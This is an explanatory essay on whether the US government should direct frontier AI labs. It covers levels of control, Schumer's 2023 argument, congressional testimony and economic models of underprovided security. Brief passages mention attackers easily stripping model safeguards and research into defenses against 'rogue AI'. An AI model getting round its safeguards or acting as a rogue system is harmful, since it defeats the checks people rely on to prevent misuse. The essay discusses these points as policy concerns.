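# Should the US Government Direct the Development of AI? The Debate over Private Labs and National Security

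## What it would mean for the government to direct AI

The debate over government direction of AI in the United States is about whether private companies or the federal government should make the main decisions about the country's most capable AI systems. Government direction means federal decisions, by any legal means, about what AI companies build, which of them may build it, when they release it and who may use it. Possible measures range from requiring companies to report test results to buying or seizing a company. People who argue about "nationalizing AI" often mean different parts of that range.

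Federal law defines AI broadly enough to include spam filters. The definition in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The dispute is over a much smaller group called frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general AI capability at a given time. The companies that build them are called frontier labs. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta and SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's company xAI, also train large models.

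Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Most frontier labs therefore keep their weights on guarded servers and sell access. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and once people have downloaded them, no company or agency can recall them. Running a frontier lab is expensive, and Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that a frontier model loses much of its value within months, when a newer one appears.

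### Why frontier models bear on national security

Cyber operations are the clearest case. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to engineers who want to fix them and to intruders who want to exploit them. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous in this respect to release to the general public, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review's 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats withholding a product because of its capabilities as accepting the central premise behind state control. The point is fair, but it settles little about who should hold the model, because a company can think a model too dangerous to sell freely and still think itself the right custodian.

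Intelligence agencies have their own interest in frontier AI. Reports in June 2026 described the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and helps protect the government's own, using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese systems. Military planners may come to depend on frontier models for logistics, targeting support and strategic warning. The worry about biological weapons is that a model could give non-experts the laboratory know-how of an expert, making it easier for them to design a pathogen. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists cyber offense, biological misuse and autonomy among the threats to national security, and reports early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Some researchers expect that process to end in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in most intellectual work. The word now has a second use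 in Washington, because an order of September 29, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons because the same chips are used for video games, logistics and medical imaging. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the chips, but Huang is right about their range of uses. A government that took charge of frontier AI would also be taking charge of office software and medical research tools, not just the technology that matters for weapons.

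### What the government already does

The federal government already funds AI research through grants under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense authorization act (House Science Committee, 2026). Private investors, however, pay for frontier models.

The government has more leverage as a customer. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, a July 2025 order required all federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. The order formally binds only the agencies, but it gives labs that want federal contracts a reason to build models that meet those requirements.

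The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, is mainly responsible for testing frontier models, which it does by agreement with the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic took part first. The department then announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, but soon took the announcement down. The Cairo Review interprets the removal as a sign of how unsettled the arrangement was.

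The government's smallest role is as a regulator of frontier models. Criminal law applies to a person who uses AI to break into a computer, as it does to any other intruder, but a lab does not need a federal license to release a model. This is deliberate. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

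### Four steps of control

The Cairo Review predicts that the US government will become more involved with the labs in stages, beginning with visibility, then conditional permission, then operational integration. It predicts a takeover only if those stages fail or a crisis intervenes. With minority shareholdings added at the far end, these stages can also serve as a scale of government control.

**Visibility** gives officials information but leaves decisions with the lab. The standard example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and report large computing clusters. It drew on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president give federal orders priority and gather information from industry for national defense. The order is no longer in force, according to *Executive Order on the Safe,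 Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. Pre-release access, in which the government uses or tests a model before the public can, also counts as visibility so long as officials cannot stop the release. Visibility is not yet direction, but without it officials would struggle to set sensible conditions on a model.

Under **permission**, the government attaches conditions to training, release or access. The test may be one that a lab already undergoes voluntarily, but a bad result leads to a halt instead of a warning. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft in which Senate negotiators sought a legal duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block models judged unsafe. Some administration officials had earlier likened their own plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve a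 drug before its maker can sell it. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* shows that both the May draft and the signed text of the June 2026 order ruled out that approach.

The state can also withdraw permission after the fact. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order corrective action after an incident, and companies that failed to comply with an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

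**Integration** brings the lab's work inside the national security system. The Cairo Review includes in it classified development, secure facilities for selected models, priority access to chips and power, and federal instructions on how a company allocates its computing capacity. The NSA's use of Mythos is an early instance, since Anthropic has placed its own engineers inside the agency to help with operations against China. That arrangement rests on consent. The DPA offers a way to proceed without it, by putting the government ahead of a company's other customers, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to change Anthropic's terms of service, an episode recounted by jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*

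**Ownership** gives the state title to all or part of a company. Schneier and Sanders propose that if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the financial markets, the United States should nationalize them and turn them into national labs under democratic control. This rescue plan would not apply to a lab that investors are still willing to fund.

The scale also helps define two terms that writers often use loosely. Hard nationalization means the government takes ownership or full operating control of a company or its models. Under soft nationalization, companies stay private, but the government gains increasing control over them through rules, contracts, access rights or pressure. Soft nationalization has no obvious threshold, because the government can tighten each form of control gradually. An agency might begin by asking a lab for a list of its large customers, then forbid sales to some of them,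 and eventually become the only distributor. It might station an inspector in the building, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants, and later ask for a seat on the board.

Too broad a definition of government direction would cover all regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify every new type of airliner, but people still consider Boeing a private company. A better test is how many of the decisions that matter most to a lab officials can overrule.

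### Why control and ownership come apart

Owning shares in a company brings a claim on profits and a vote, but control of a frontier model depends on other powers. The Cairo Review lists these as custody of the model's weights, authority over when it is released, control over which customers may use it, and the final say in disagreements. A government can hold any of these powers without owning shares.

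The government can also own shares without having any of these powers. OpenAI discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). A stake that size would let the government share in the gains, but not outvote other shareholders or delay a release. Sharing in the gains was part of the appeal, as politicians were asking whether Americans would benefit from the industry's valuations. The nearest precedent, the federal stake in the chipmaker Intel, came without a board seat. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House as of early July.

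By contrast, the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac while private investors kept their shares. In September 2008, a federal regulator took over the companies' management and replaced their chief executives. That takeover counts as hard nationalization because it gave the government full operating control, which a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would not do.

For a government whose aims are limited to security, this makes ownership look likely to bring more trouble than benefit. A direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that courts could not resolve quickly, and it would leave the state running a consumer business. The Cairo Review therefore expects an arrangement closer to the defense industry's, in which firms stay private but work with security clearances, mandatory reporting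 and an obligation to put the government first in a crisis. This forecast is plausible if officials see AI as one security problem among several, but less so if they come to believe that superintelligence is near, because legal and financial obstacles tend to constrain a government less when it is frightened enough.

Besides the lab and the state, a few large cloud companies also have some control over frontier models, because they own the computers the models run on. When the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its Fable 5 model in 2026, public reports suggested that Amazon's cloud business had warned officials.

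### Three questions that the debate runs together

Much of the argument about government and AI goes wrong because an answer to one question passes for an answer to another.

Economists use two ideas to judge whether protection against dangerous AI needs the state. A public good protects or benefits everyone whether or not they pay, so private buyers fund too little of it. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. If thieves copy a lab's weights and use them to attack hospitals, the lab bears only a fraction of the harm, so it may spend too little on guarding the weights. Even if it does, the state could respond without deciding what the lab builds. It could harden its own networks, coordinate the repair of software flaws and prosecute intruders, all of which the June 2026 order provides for.

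The government could set conditions on what the labs do and still let them choose their own research, as aircraft makers do under safety certification. Anyone who favors this has to show that private caution and ordinary liability are not enough, and that officials can write conditions that catch dangerous models without stopping harmless ones.

Comparisons to the Manhattan Project raise the question of whether the government should choose the direction of AI development or build the systems itself. The answer depends on whether officials would choose better than the labs, whether a federal project could keep the researchers and pay for the computing, and who would restrain a government that alone held the most capable models.

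A person can believe that security requires the state and that releasing a model should require a license, yet still oppose a federal AI project. Someone else might want the government to build its own models for defense and leave the private labs alone. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, argued that the private sector could not protect the country. His claim was about whether the state is needed. Arguing for licensing requires further premises, and arguing for a federal project requires even more.

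### US policy in December 2026

Under federal policy, labs give the government visibility into their models voluntarily, some integration happens through contracts, and labs do not generally need the government's permission. The White House's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets developers give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord in which they agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and adopt minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that these pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Members of Congress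 had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The power to block an unsafe model was among the proposals but had not been enacted.

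## The argument made in Congress in 2023

On June 21, 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chuck Schumer spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that works on national security. Schumer, a New York Democrat, used the speech to start the Senate's work on AI legislation. His claim that the private sector cannot protect the country comes near the beginning and takes up only a few lines. In the prepared text, Schumer's *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

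- Many developers may mean well, but there will always be rogue actors, unscrupulous companies and foreign adversaries who want to do harm.
- Companies may not add safeguards on their own, especially if their competitors do not have to.
- If the government does not step in, nobody else can take its place.
- Congress therefore has to act.

Bad actors and competition call for different remedies. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model will not obey an American safety rule, so the remedy is defense. A common rule might solve the problem of competition between law-abiding companies. If every lab had to run the same tests before a release, no lab would lose customers by running them.

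Schumer gave the least support to the claim that nobody else could do the government's job. He only asked, "if the government doesn't step in, who will fill its place?" Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, insurers can refuse to cover a careless one, and companies can agree on standards among themselves. Schumer's argument works only if these alternatives fall short, and he did not discuss them.

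Even if they fall short, Congress would not necessarily do better. Schumer himself told the audience that experts were not sure which questions policymakers should be asking, and that success was "not guaranteed".

He also used "security" very broadly, to cover threats from foreign adversaries and extortionists as well as the truck drivers and office workers who might lose their jobs to AI. A government needs powers over a handful of labs to protect the country from stolen models, but having to protect people's jobs as well would give it a reason to interfere with almost any use of AI.

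### "And" or "in"

Sources differ on the wording of the key sentence. The Senate's release reads "Individuals and the private sector can't do the work of protecting our country." Fortune (2023), carrying an Associated Press report, and the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2023) also printed "and". The transcript published by CSIS (2023) and the news outlet NTD have "Individuals in the private sector" instead.

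With "and", the claim is that neither private citizens nor companies can protect the country. With "in", the claim is about people who work at companies, such as an engineer who wants to be more careful than the boss allows. This leaves open whether companies could protect the country by acting together, so someone who favors industry self-regulation could accept the "in" version and reject the "and" version.

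Schumer probably said "and". The two words are hard to tell apart in speech, and CSIS asks readers to check quotations against the recording. Its transcript has other apparent errors, such as "rebel groups" where both the prepared text and NTD have "rogue groups". Some reporters also printed "and", but they may have copied it from the prepared text, so their agreement is weak evidence.

In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, delivered in the Senate in October 2023, Schumer said it was not reasonable to expect all companies to act on their own, and even less reasonable to expect them to act in concert.

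### Did Schumer want the government to direct AI?

NTD's *Schumer Announces Framework for Regulating AI ‘Revolution’* (2023) put the sentence under the subheading "Government to Direct AI Development" and said that Schumer "intended for government to direct the evolution of the technology". As evidence, it cited his question about who would fill the government's place and his claim about the private sector. But Schumer could believe that companies cannot protect the country without planning to direct them, so the intention was NTD's inference.

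Most of Schumer's speech leans against government direction of AI. He called innovation the "north star" of his framework and warned that forcing companies to reveal their intellectual property would be harmful. When the moderator asked how his approach compared with China's, he said that President Xi and a few others could simply decide what was needed there, and that this was "not going to happen here".

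Schumer also asked whether federal intervention to encourage innovation was "necessary at all", or whether the private sector should develop on its own. The question was about taxes and spending. It shows that he was undecided about subsidies, but not that he was willing to leave safety to the companies.

NTD's reading has some support. Schumer wanted to regulate how companies develop AI as well as how they sell it, and to ban some practices. He also wanted to require companies to build systems that explain to users, in simple terms, why a model gave a particular answer. He said that even experts did not always know why, so a strict version of that rule might have kept every chatbot of 2023 off the market. Such a requirement would have given officials a say in what the labs build.

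Still, Schumer described a private industry under regulation. He was clearest in October, when he told the Senate that the private sector does a good job on "transformational innovation", with some help, but that "only the government can provide the guardrails".

### What witnesses asked Congress for

Several witnesses that year asked for more specific federal powers than Schumer did. Jason Matheny, then president of the research organization RAND and a former White House official, made the security case in the most detail. In March, he told senators that commercial companies were driving the technology and were often outside the country's national security frameworks (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). Most of the people able to assess it also worked in the private sector. In April, he said that new cyber and biological weapons with no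 reliable defense kept him up at night (Matheny, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). He thought they would most likely come from models stolen from the United States or built with American technology.

Matheny's account of the danger differs from Schumer's in that the malicious actors, whom Schumer treats as separate from well-meaning developers, may be using those developers' own models. This gives the government a reason to take an interest in a lab's security.

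His proposals followed from that. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. He also wanted Pentagon contracts to require AI developers to screen their customers and protect their models from theft. The day after Schumer's speech, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) gave a House committee examples of reporting thresholds: more than 1,000 AI chips, 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a training run, or 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. President Biden's executive order that October used the same 10<sup>26</sup> figure. Most of these measures would only let the government see what AI developers were doing. One of his research ideas went further,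 calling for controls embedded in AI chips that would stop anyone from developing a large model without safeguards.

At the April hearing, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells software to the military, complained instead that the armed forces could not use any of the leading language models on their secret networks, which he called "a massive market failure". He said the US government bought 95 percent of all integrated circuits in the late 1960s and should try to become that kind of customer for AI. Palantir would benefit if the government did so, though purchasing does give the government leverage.

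OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the boldest request from industry on May 16, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he suggested that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. Axios (2023) reported that he told the Republican senator Lindsey Graham that an agency should be able to issue licenses and take them away. If a company needed a license to develop a model, officials could stop the project before training began. That is a larger power than anything in Schumer's speech. A license requirement would also have been easier for OpenAI to meet than for a small rival.

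The other two witnesses disagreed about how far regulation should go. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a Cabinet-level organization for AI and summarized the big companies' preferred plan as "Trust us". Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Graham and three Democratic senators at the hearing, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

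On July 25 the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. Amodei warned that within two to three years AI could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a large biological attack. He asked for a secure supply chain and for testing and auditing of powerful new models. Russell wanted the government to force companies to withdraw systems that broke the rules from the market. Bengio wanted several highly secure laboratories, under multilateral oversight, to research defenses against rogue AI. Of these proposals, his came closest to public development of AI, but the laboratories' purpose was protection, and private companies would have continued building their own models.

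The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation in September. Under their proposal, companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models would need a license from an independent body, which could also audit them. They also wanted to let people sue AI companies for harm, and to restrict exports of advanced models and chips to China and other adversaries.

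### Objections in Congress

The lawmakers who objected in 2023 mostly argued against a slowdown or a new regulator, since the leading proposals did not include a federal takeover of the labs. For example, Mike Waltz, a Republican representative from Florida, said on June 5 that "tapping the brakes could actually be incredibly dangerous" because the Chinese Communist Party would not do the same. He said he would take a poorly regulated Western AI over one developed by the Chinese state if those were the only two choices. NTD presented his remarks as a contrary view to Schumer's, but Waltz made them more than two weeks before Schumer's speech.

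NTD left out part of what Waltz said. MeriTalk's Cate Burgan reported that he also wanted Congress to slow things down before a "full breakout", to allow time to put a regulatory structure in place. He favored a small select committee of members who understood the subject, because he thought Congress was as likely to "muck this up" as to help. Together, his remarks describe a dilemma that he did not claim to have solved.

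Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, opposed delay more firmly. That March, Bengio, Russell and many others had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Rounds told the April hearing that the greater risk was "taking a pause while our competitors leap ahead", as quoted by TechTarget. Opposing a pause was compatible with wanting the government closely involved, and Rounds became one of Schumer's three partners in the Senate's AI work.

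Rivalry with China is a reason to avoid delay, whether private companies or the government develops AI. A politician who thought China was about to win could just as well demand a federal crash program. Safety rules would not necessarily make the United States lose its lead, either. Matheny told the House committee in June that safety standards had helped the American aviation, car and drug industries win customers' trust. He added that a major AI accident could end the country's lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power.

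Hawley's objection applies more directly to federal control. At the May hearing, months before he endorsed a licensing body, he said that regulatory agencies usually end up captured by the companies they are supposed to watch. He suggested letting people who were harmed sue AI companies instead. The September framework included both a licensing body and the right to sue, so Hawley seems to have decided that lawsuits alone were not enough.

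Durbin supported a new agency but had doubts about the Senate. He told the hearing that its founders had designed it to "slow things down" and that it had a humbling record on fast-moving technology. This was a serious problem for Schumer, whose whole plan depended on Congress moving quickly.

### The Insight Forums

Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow, so he and three other senators held nine closed meetings that autumn, called AI Insight Forums, with more than 150 experts. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican and one of the hosts, said in November that he had been "a little surprised" by how little the participants argued over the government's role, according to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023). They may have agreed partly because "a role for government" is vague enough for almost anyone to accept. After the October forum on innovation, Schumer reported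 universal agreement that Congress should invest heavily in AI, a conclusion in which the researchers and companies present had an obvious interest.

The last forum, on December 6, was about national security, but senators spent little of it on Schumer's claim about the private sector. Miller counted 21 participants, largely from technology and defense companies, with two civil liberties groups and one labor union. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, asked how to keep America's lead over China and how to get the most advanced systems to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. At the end, Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, listed the points of consensus, which did not include safeguards: American leadership in AI was an advantage, keeping it required more defense spending, and China was the only real competitor.

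Foreign adversaries were cited in June as a reason to restrain the misuse of AI, but by December as a reason to buy more of it. Brandon Tseng, the president of the drone maker Shield AI, went further in *Written Statement* (2023), recommending "appropriate regulatory waivers" for AI used in national security. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that enforceable safeguards in this area had "barely taken shape". Matthew Biggs, who led a union of federal engineers, wanted the government to keep its core capabilities in-house rather than hand them to contractors.

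The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, an investor in several AI companies, raised the control of dangerous models in *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*. He wrote that a sophisticated attacker could apparently remove a model's safeguards easily, and he estimated that cheaper models, many of them open, were only eighteen months to two years behind the frontier. He therefore wanted thresholds for dangerous abilities, at which developers would stop and consider how to handle a model. The short lag is also a reason not to rely only on controlling the leading labs, because similar abilities would soon be available elsewhere.

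A forum that same morning had covered catastrophic risks. Schumer opened it by asking each of the seventeen participants for the probability that advanced AI would end in disaster. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. Russell's account is one participant's impression of a closed meeting, but it is the kind of evidence Schumer needed to support his doubt that companies would restrain themselves.

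### The 2024 roadmap and what became law

At CSIS, Schumer had said that legislation would take months. Eleven months later, on May 15, 2024, the four senators published a 31-page roadmap instead of a bill. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024) called for Congress to gradually raise funding for AI innovation outside defense to at least $32 billion a year. That figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal panel that Schmidt had chaired and on which Matheny had served. The roadmap also listed priorities for defense but did not propose a funding amount for them.

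The senators left the rules to the Senate's committees. *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (2024), published in Open Legal Blog Archive, noted that, unlike the European Union, they did not contemplate a comprehensive AI law. The main recommendations did not include the licensing body that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted. Schumer had also scaled back his ambitions. CIO Dive reported that he told the Senate that day that Congress "can't and won't solve every challenge" AI presents.

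*US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) lists a proposal that would have involved the government much more in the labs' work. It called for determining when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. The senators based the idea on Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets, which can cover information that private citizens produce without government help. A lab whose AI model was classified in a similar way could lose the right to sell it, or even to show it to most of its own staff. The senators asked only for a framework, but the proposal shows how concern about theft can lead to federal control over a private product.

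Little of the roadmap became law. DLA Piper's *Senate unveils long anticipated AI roadmap* (2024) describes two of the bills the senators endorsed. The CREATE AI Act would have given researchers free or cheap access to computing power and data, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act would have set up federal standards and tests for AI. Both bills expired when the congressional term ended in January 2025. The DEFIANCE Act, which would have let victims of AI-generated pornography sue, first failed in the Senate because one senator objected. The Senate passed it later in the summer of 2024, but the House did not.

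The clearest success was the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The senators had called for such a law, but it does not affect who controls frontier models. BABL AI's *Group of U.S. Senators Unveils Comprehensive Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* described the $32 billion as still "aspirational" in the summer of 2025, when Congress had passed no broad AI law and the states had taken the lead.

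Schumer has continued to press the security argument while in the minority. In May 2026 he wrote to the Department of Homeland Security to ask how it would help state and local governments find and repair software flaws before hackers used AI to exploit them. Route Fifty's *‘No time to waste’ in prepping governments for AI cyber threats* (2026) quotes him saying there was "no excuse" for the department's delay. He was worried about disruption to hospitals and energy grids.

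## Why private firms may supply too little security

Schumer doubted that companies would add safeguards if their competitors did not have to. Economists have several reasons to expect private firms to supply too little security, and some of these reasons apply even to a carefully managed firm with no competitors. They call for different remedies, few of which involve the government deciding what a lab builds.

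### Protection that nobody can sell

National defense is the textbook example of a public good. An air force that deters an attack on Ohio protects every household in the state, and protecting one leaves no less protection for the next. Few households would buy such a service from a company, because each could wait for its neighbors to pay. Paul Samuelson gave the theory its modern form in 1954, as Pickhardt (2009) recounts in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*. To find the right amount of a public good, an economist adds up what a little more of it would be worth to everyone and compares the total with the cost, whereas each buyer in a market counts only their own benefit.

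Some protection against dangerous AI also benefits those who don't pay for it. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use a free program with a flaw that would cost $1 million to repair, and that the repair is worth $10,000 to each of them. The repair would be worth $10 million in total, but no hospital would pay for it alone. Similarly, Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that labs probably do too little exploratory safety research, because one lab pays the upfront cost and its rivals can use the results.

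Other kinds of security are ordinary private goods. A lab that guards its weights protects its own product from theft, and customers will pay more for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. Trout therefore expects competition to deal reasonably well with frequent small accidents, but badly with rare catastrophes that few customers consider when they choose a model.

Even for a true public good, the theory shows only that the government may have to pay for it. The Pentagon, for example, buys its fighter jets from private companies.

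### A safeguard that a firm would decline

When a firm's product harms outsiders, a court can make the firm bear that cost, but only up to the value of what the firm owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces a possible liability of $100,000. That person will take no more care than if the liability were $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose.

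The same thing can happen on a much larger scale. In an example with invented numbers, an AI disaster would cost society $10 trillion, but the firm that might cause it is worth $1 trillion and can lose no more than that. The firm could spend $20 billion on a safeguard that lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point.

- Society's expected gain is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion.
- The firm's expected gain is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion.

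Society would gain five times the safeguard's cost, but the firm would gain only half of it, so the firm doesn't adopt the safeguard. This assumes that the firm cares only about its average financial result and that a disaster would certainly bankrupt it. If there were an even chance that nobody could prove who was responsible, the safeguard would be worth only $5 billion to the firm. Managers who feared that a disaster would harm their own families would value it more.

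A more valuable firm has more to lose. A firm worth $2 trillion would break even on the safeguard, and one worth $3 trillion would buy it. But the $3 trillion firm would turn down a second, equally effective safeguard that cost $50 billion, even though society would gain from it. A firm would have to be worth $10 trillion to have as much at stake as everyone else.

The firm's incentive also depends on the liability rule. The example uses strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose the chance of disaster is 3 percent without the safeguard and 2 percent with it, and that courts regard the safeguard as proper care. Without the safeguard, the firm now faces an expected loss of $30 billion. Installing it costs $20 billion and removes all liability, so the firm installs it. Shavell shows in general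 that negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Negligence would be difficult to apply to AI because a court would have to decide what proper care meant for a technology that had existed for only a few months.

Liability insurance could also change the firm's decision. If an insurer covered the full $10 trillion and could check whether the safeguard was in place, installing it would cut a fair premium by $100 billion. But the firm would not buy this policy voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay itself. The government could make insurance compulsory. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, but weakens them when they cannot. In the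 example, a fully insured firm whose premium never changed would gain nothing from the safeguard, compared with $10 billion without insurance.

Nobody sells $10 trillion of coverage. Trout estimates that any company can buy at most about $20 billion, and that American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion. A $20 billion policy would raise the safeguard's combined value to the firm and its insurer from $10 billion to $10.2 billion.

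Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, had treated firms' inability to pay as the main problem, and was surprised to conclude in 2025 that it was not. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all survive a $20 billion judgment, though several startups might not. The startups' finances have changed greatly since then. The more important limitation is that $20 billion is only a five-hundredth of the loss in the example.

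A subsidy or a mandate would get the safeguard installed more directly. If the government contributed $11 billion, the firm would pay $9 billion for something worth $10 billion to it, but it would have a reason to exaggerate the cost. If the government required the safeguard instead, the firm would be $10 billion worse off and society $80 billion better off. That result depends on officials being right about how well the safeguard works. If it lowered the chance of disaster by only a tenth of a percentage point, society would spend $20 billion for a benefit of $10 billion. A mandate also doesn't make the firm pay for the remaining risk, so a firm that has installed everything the rules require may still take on projects that are too dangerous to be worth doing.

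### Threats that only the government can see

A firm may also undervalue a safeguard because it does not know who is trying to get in. Suppose American intelligence learns from an intercepted message that a foreign service has recruited one of a lab's engineers. The lab decides how much to spend on security without knowing this. Even a firm worth $10 trillion would decline the $20 billion safeguard if it thought the reduction in risk was a tenth of the true figure.

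Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risks, whether the firm can pay, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. A firm usually knows its own risks best, which favors letting it decide and holding it liable. In espionage, however, a government agency knows about the attacker, while the lab knows its own models and network. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) warns that a government agency would struggle to learn as much as the well-resourced AI firms it was assessing.

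Labs and the government could share what they know, for example through briefings for lab employees with security clearances. But an agency may withhold a warning that would expose its source, or not disclose a software flaw that it wants to exploit. Officials might then want to tell a lab to remove an employee or shut down a server without explaining why. This is a reason to let the government give labs orders, but only about security.

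### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry that competition makes developers careless. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

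A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team minds losing as much as it minds a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is large, the gaps in skill between teams are usually wide, so skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is the added danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

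*s* = μ / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

When more teams compete, each is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter and it takes fewer precautions. The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
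| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In these cases, information makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the leader needs only enough speed to discourage the second-place team, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but here it can do the opposite. If skill matters a great deal, a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

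Reducing enmity always helps. Halving enmity in the first row of the table cuts the risk from 60 percent to 20 percent for five teams that know nothing about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

The model is very simple. It assumes that teams choose their safety level once, that precautions always slow them down, that only one team can win, and that no customer, court or regulator influences them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster would hit every firm equally. Unlike the firm in the $10 trillion example, which was careless because most of the harm would fall on others, the teams in the race risk a disaster even though they would lose everything in it.

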